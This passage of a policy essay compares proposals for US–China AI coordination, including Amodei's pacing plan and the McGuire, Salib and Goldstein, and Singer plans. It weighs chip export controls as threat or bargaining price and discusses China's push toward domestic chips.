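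Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

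He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He thinks researchers can learn this from today's models, so the extra time would be useful.

But a year or two is longer than the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China would slow down somewhat too, but even then Amodei would need a larger lead or Chinese cooperation to get the full two years safely.

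Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants to combine pressure on China with negotiation. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. He would stop chip sales to China and penalise distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself might come later. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

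According to The Indian Express, he argues that a wider lead over the next three to five years could create more room to negotiate limits. That doesn't fit well with his warning about the internet, because if a dangerous swarm could exist within a year, the limits on China would come several years too late to prevent a Chinese one. He is relying on the narrow agreements and American companies' own restraint for the period of greatest danger.

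In 2024 Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to develop AI quickly, gain a lasting advantage and admit China last. When the Chinese company DeepSeek did well in early 2025, he called export controls "even more existentially important", in a passage quoted by ChinaTalk. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* reports that in his long essay of early 2026 he still wanted democracies to outpace autocracies, but to do so carefully. By September he still supported chip controls, but he now wanted to use part of the lead for safety and would accept some agreements with China before the lead was decisive.

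In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing an American law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He repeated that the United States should seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". One condition Chinese state media set before the September talks was proof that any rules would also bind American companies, and such a law would help meet it. But if the United States had already slowed down, China might see no need to give anything in return.

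Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a Reuters report of his view that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese response was also hostile. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development". Some of that hostility may be a reaction to Amodei's language. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser wrote that Amodei could hardly expect China to negotiate after he called it a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. Chinese leaders, though, are likely to care more about the chips than about how Amodei describes China.

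Ten days before Xi reached Washington, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised against relying on the two leaders to slow AI down, but also against ruling it out. Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda. The paper's caution was justified, since the closest they have come to a slowdown is their apparent agreement in Shenzhen that some minimal limits would be good.

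### Chips as a threat and chips as a price

Each plan includes chip controls and some form of talks, but the plans differ in what China would have to do and what it would get. Singer, by comparison, wants talks without any bargain over chips.

| | What the US offers | What it threatens | When | What China must do first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Modest limits on American AI | Reprisal for cheating; tight controls in any case | When China is far behind | Give up hope of catching up |
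| Salib and Goldstein | A mutual slowdown that does not fix China in second place | Throttling | When the US is willing to slow down too | Agree to slow down |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements, perhaps a joint speed limit later | Nothing specific; tight controls in any case | Narrow deals early, broad ones after the lead has grown | Accept checks on compliance |
| Singer | An exchange on testing for extreme risks | Nothing | Now | Take extreme risks seriously |

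McGuire and Amodei would keep the chip controls however well China behaved. The controls would weaken China but give it no reason to comply, because compliance would not end them. Salib and Goldstein's threat gives China a reason to comply, but it also makes the controls negotiable.

Singer and his Carnegie colleague Sheehan have a strong case against trading chips for safety testing. China has its own reasons to test its models, so the United States might give up chips for something China would have done anyway. The chips would also make Chinese models more powerful, and therefore more dangerous if China doesn't keep its promises.

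The first of these objections does not apply to a slowdown. China will not slow down without getting something in return while it thinks it can still win, so making an offer is reasonable. The second objection still applies, and it is a good reason to offer rented computing power that the United States can withdraw. Singer would presumably still refuse, since he considers a grand bargain undesirable. Phillips-Robins, also at Carnegie, is more flexible about the chips themselves. After the H200 decision, he suggested that the administration limit the number of chips and use each shipment as leverage, as it had done with chip sales to the Middle East. But he wanted to preserve the American advantage, not to obtain safety commitments.

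### Whether China learns to do without

All this leverage depends on China continuing to need American chips. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that export restrictions work for a while but encourage other suppliers, who tend to stay in business afterwards. It cites a Chinese model released in June that may match Anthropic's Mythos at cybersecurity and was reportedly trained on Chinese chips. The comparison with Mythos is doubtful because Chinese companies still trail on harder hacking tasks, but the use of Chinese chips is plausible.

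China's response to the H200 supports the same conclusion. The United States let each company it cleared buy up to 75,000 of the chips. According to *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a Tech Trenches blog post that draws on Reuters' reporting, Beijing told its companies to pause their orders and steered them to Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Some local governments subsidised data centres that switched.

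However, Beijing did this when the United States was loosening its controls. If Chinese leaders want independence whether or not Americans sell them chips, they will learn little new from more pressure. GZERO Media makes a similar point against Nvidia's claim that sales would keep China dependent. It says China already relied heavily on American chips, as the smuggling showed, and was building its own industry anyway.

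China also does not yet have the independence it wants. Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working* quotes the Institute for Progress, which expected Huawei to have no match for the H200 until the end of 2027 and put Chinese production at 1–2% of American production in 2026. The institute estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have between 21 and 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced that year as China. Chinese companies would still like to have American chips, even if their government would prefer that they didn't.

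The threat to throttle is probably real for now and will weaken as Chinese production grows. Salib and Goldstein's plan would therefore be most effective in the next year or two. McGuire and Amodei would each wait longer for a serious deal, so they need the shortage to last. A Huawei chip that matched the H200 in 2027 would not end the shortage by itself, because Huawei would also have to make millions of them.

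A complete cut-off also reduces American leverage over China. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, the political scientist McFaul argues for only partly separating the two economies, because a China that depends on trade has more to lose from a war over Taiwan. The same reasoning applies to an AI agreement. If the United States has already closed every route to its chips, as McGuire recommends, it cannot threaten further cuts when China breaks a promise. It could still offer to reopen a route, but McGuire rules that out.

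Each country can also put pressure on the other by restricting access to its AI models. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes how the United States began using export controls to decide who may use American models, while China moved towards closing its best models to outsiders and told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's. He adds that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. China can't take back the models that Americans have already downloaded, but it could put pressure on the United States by withholding the next ones. These restrictions would make Singer's exchange on testing less useful, because each side's experts would have fewer of the other side's models to examine.

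MacCarthy sees dialogue as a way out of this escalation, and the talks survived the November rule. But they didn't require any major concession from China, so they don't show whether pressure would help win a limit on its AI or prevent one. The United States could soon test this on a small scale. The Commerce Department could grant some of the licences that overseas data centres need by February on condition that the customer give notice before any large training run, and see whether Beijing lets its companies accept.
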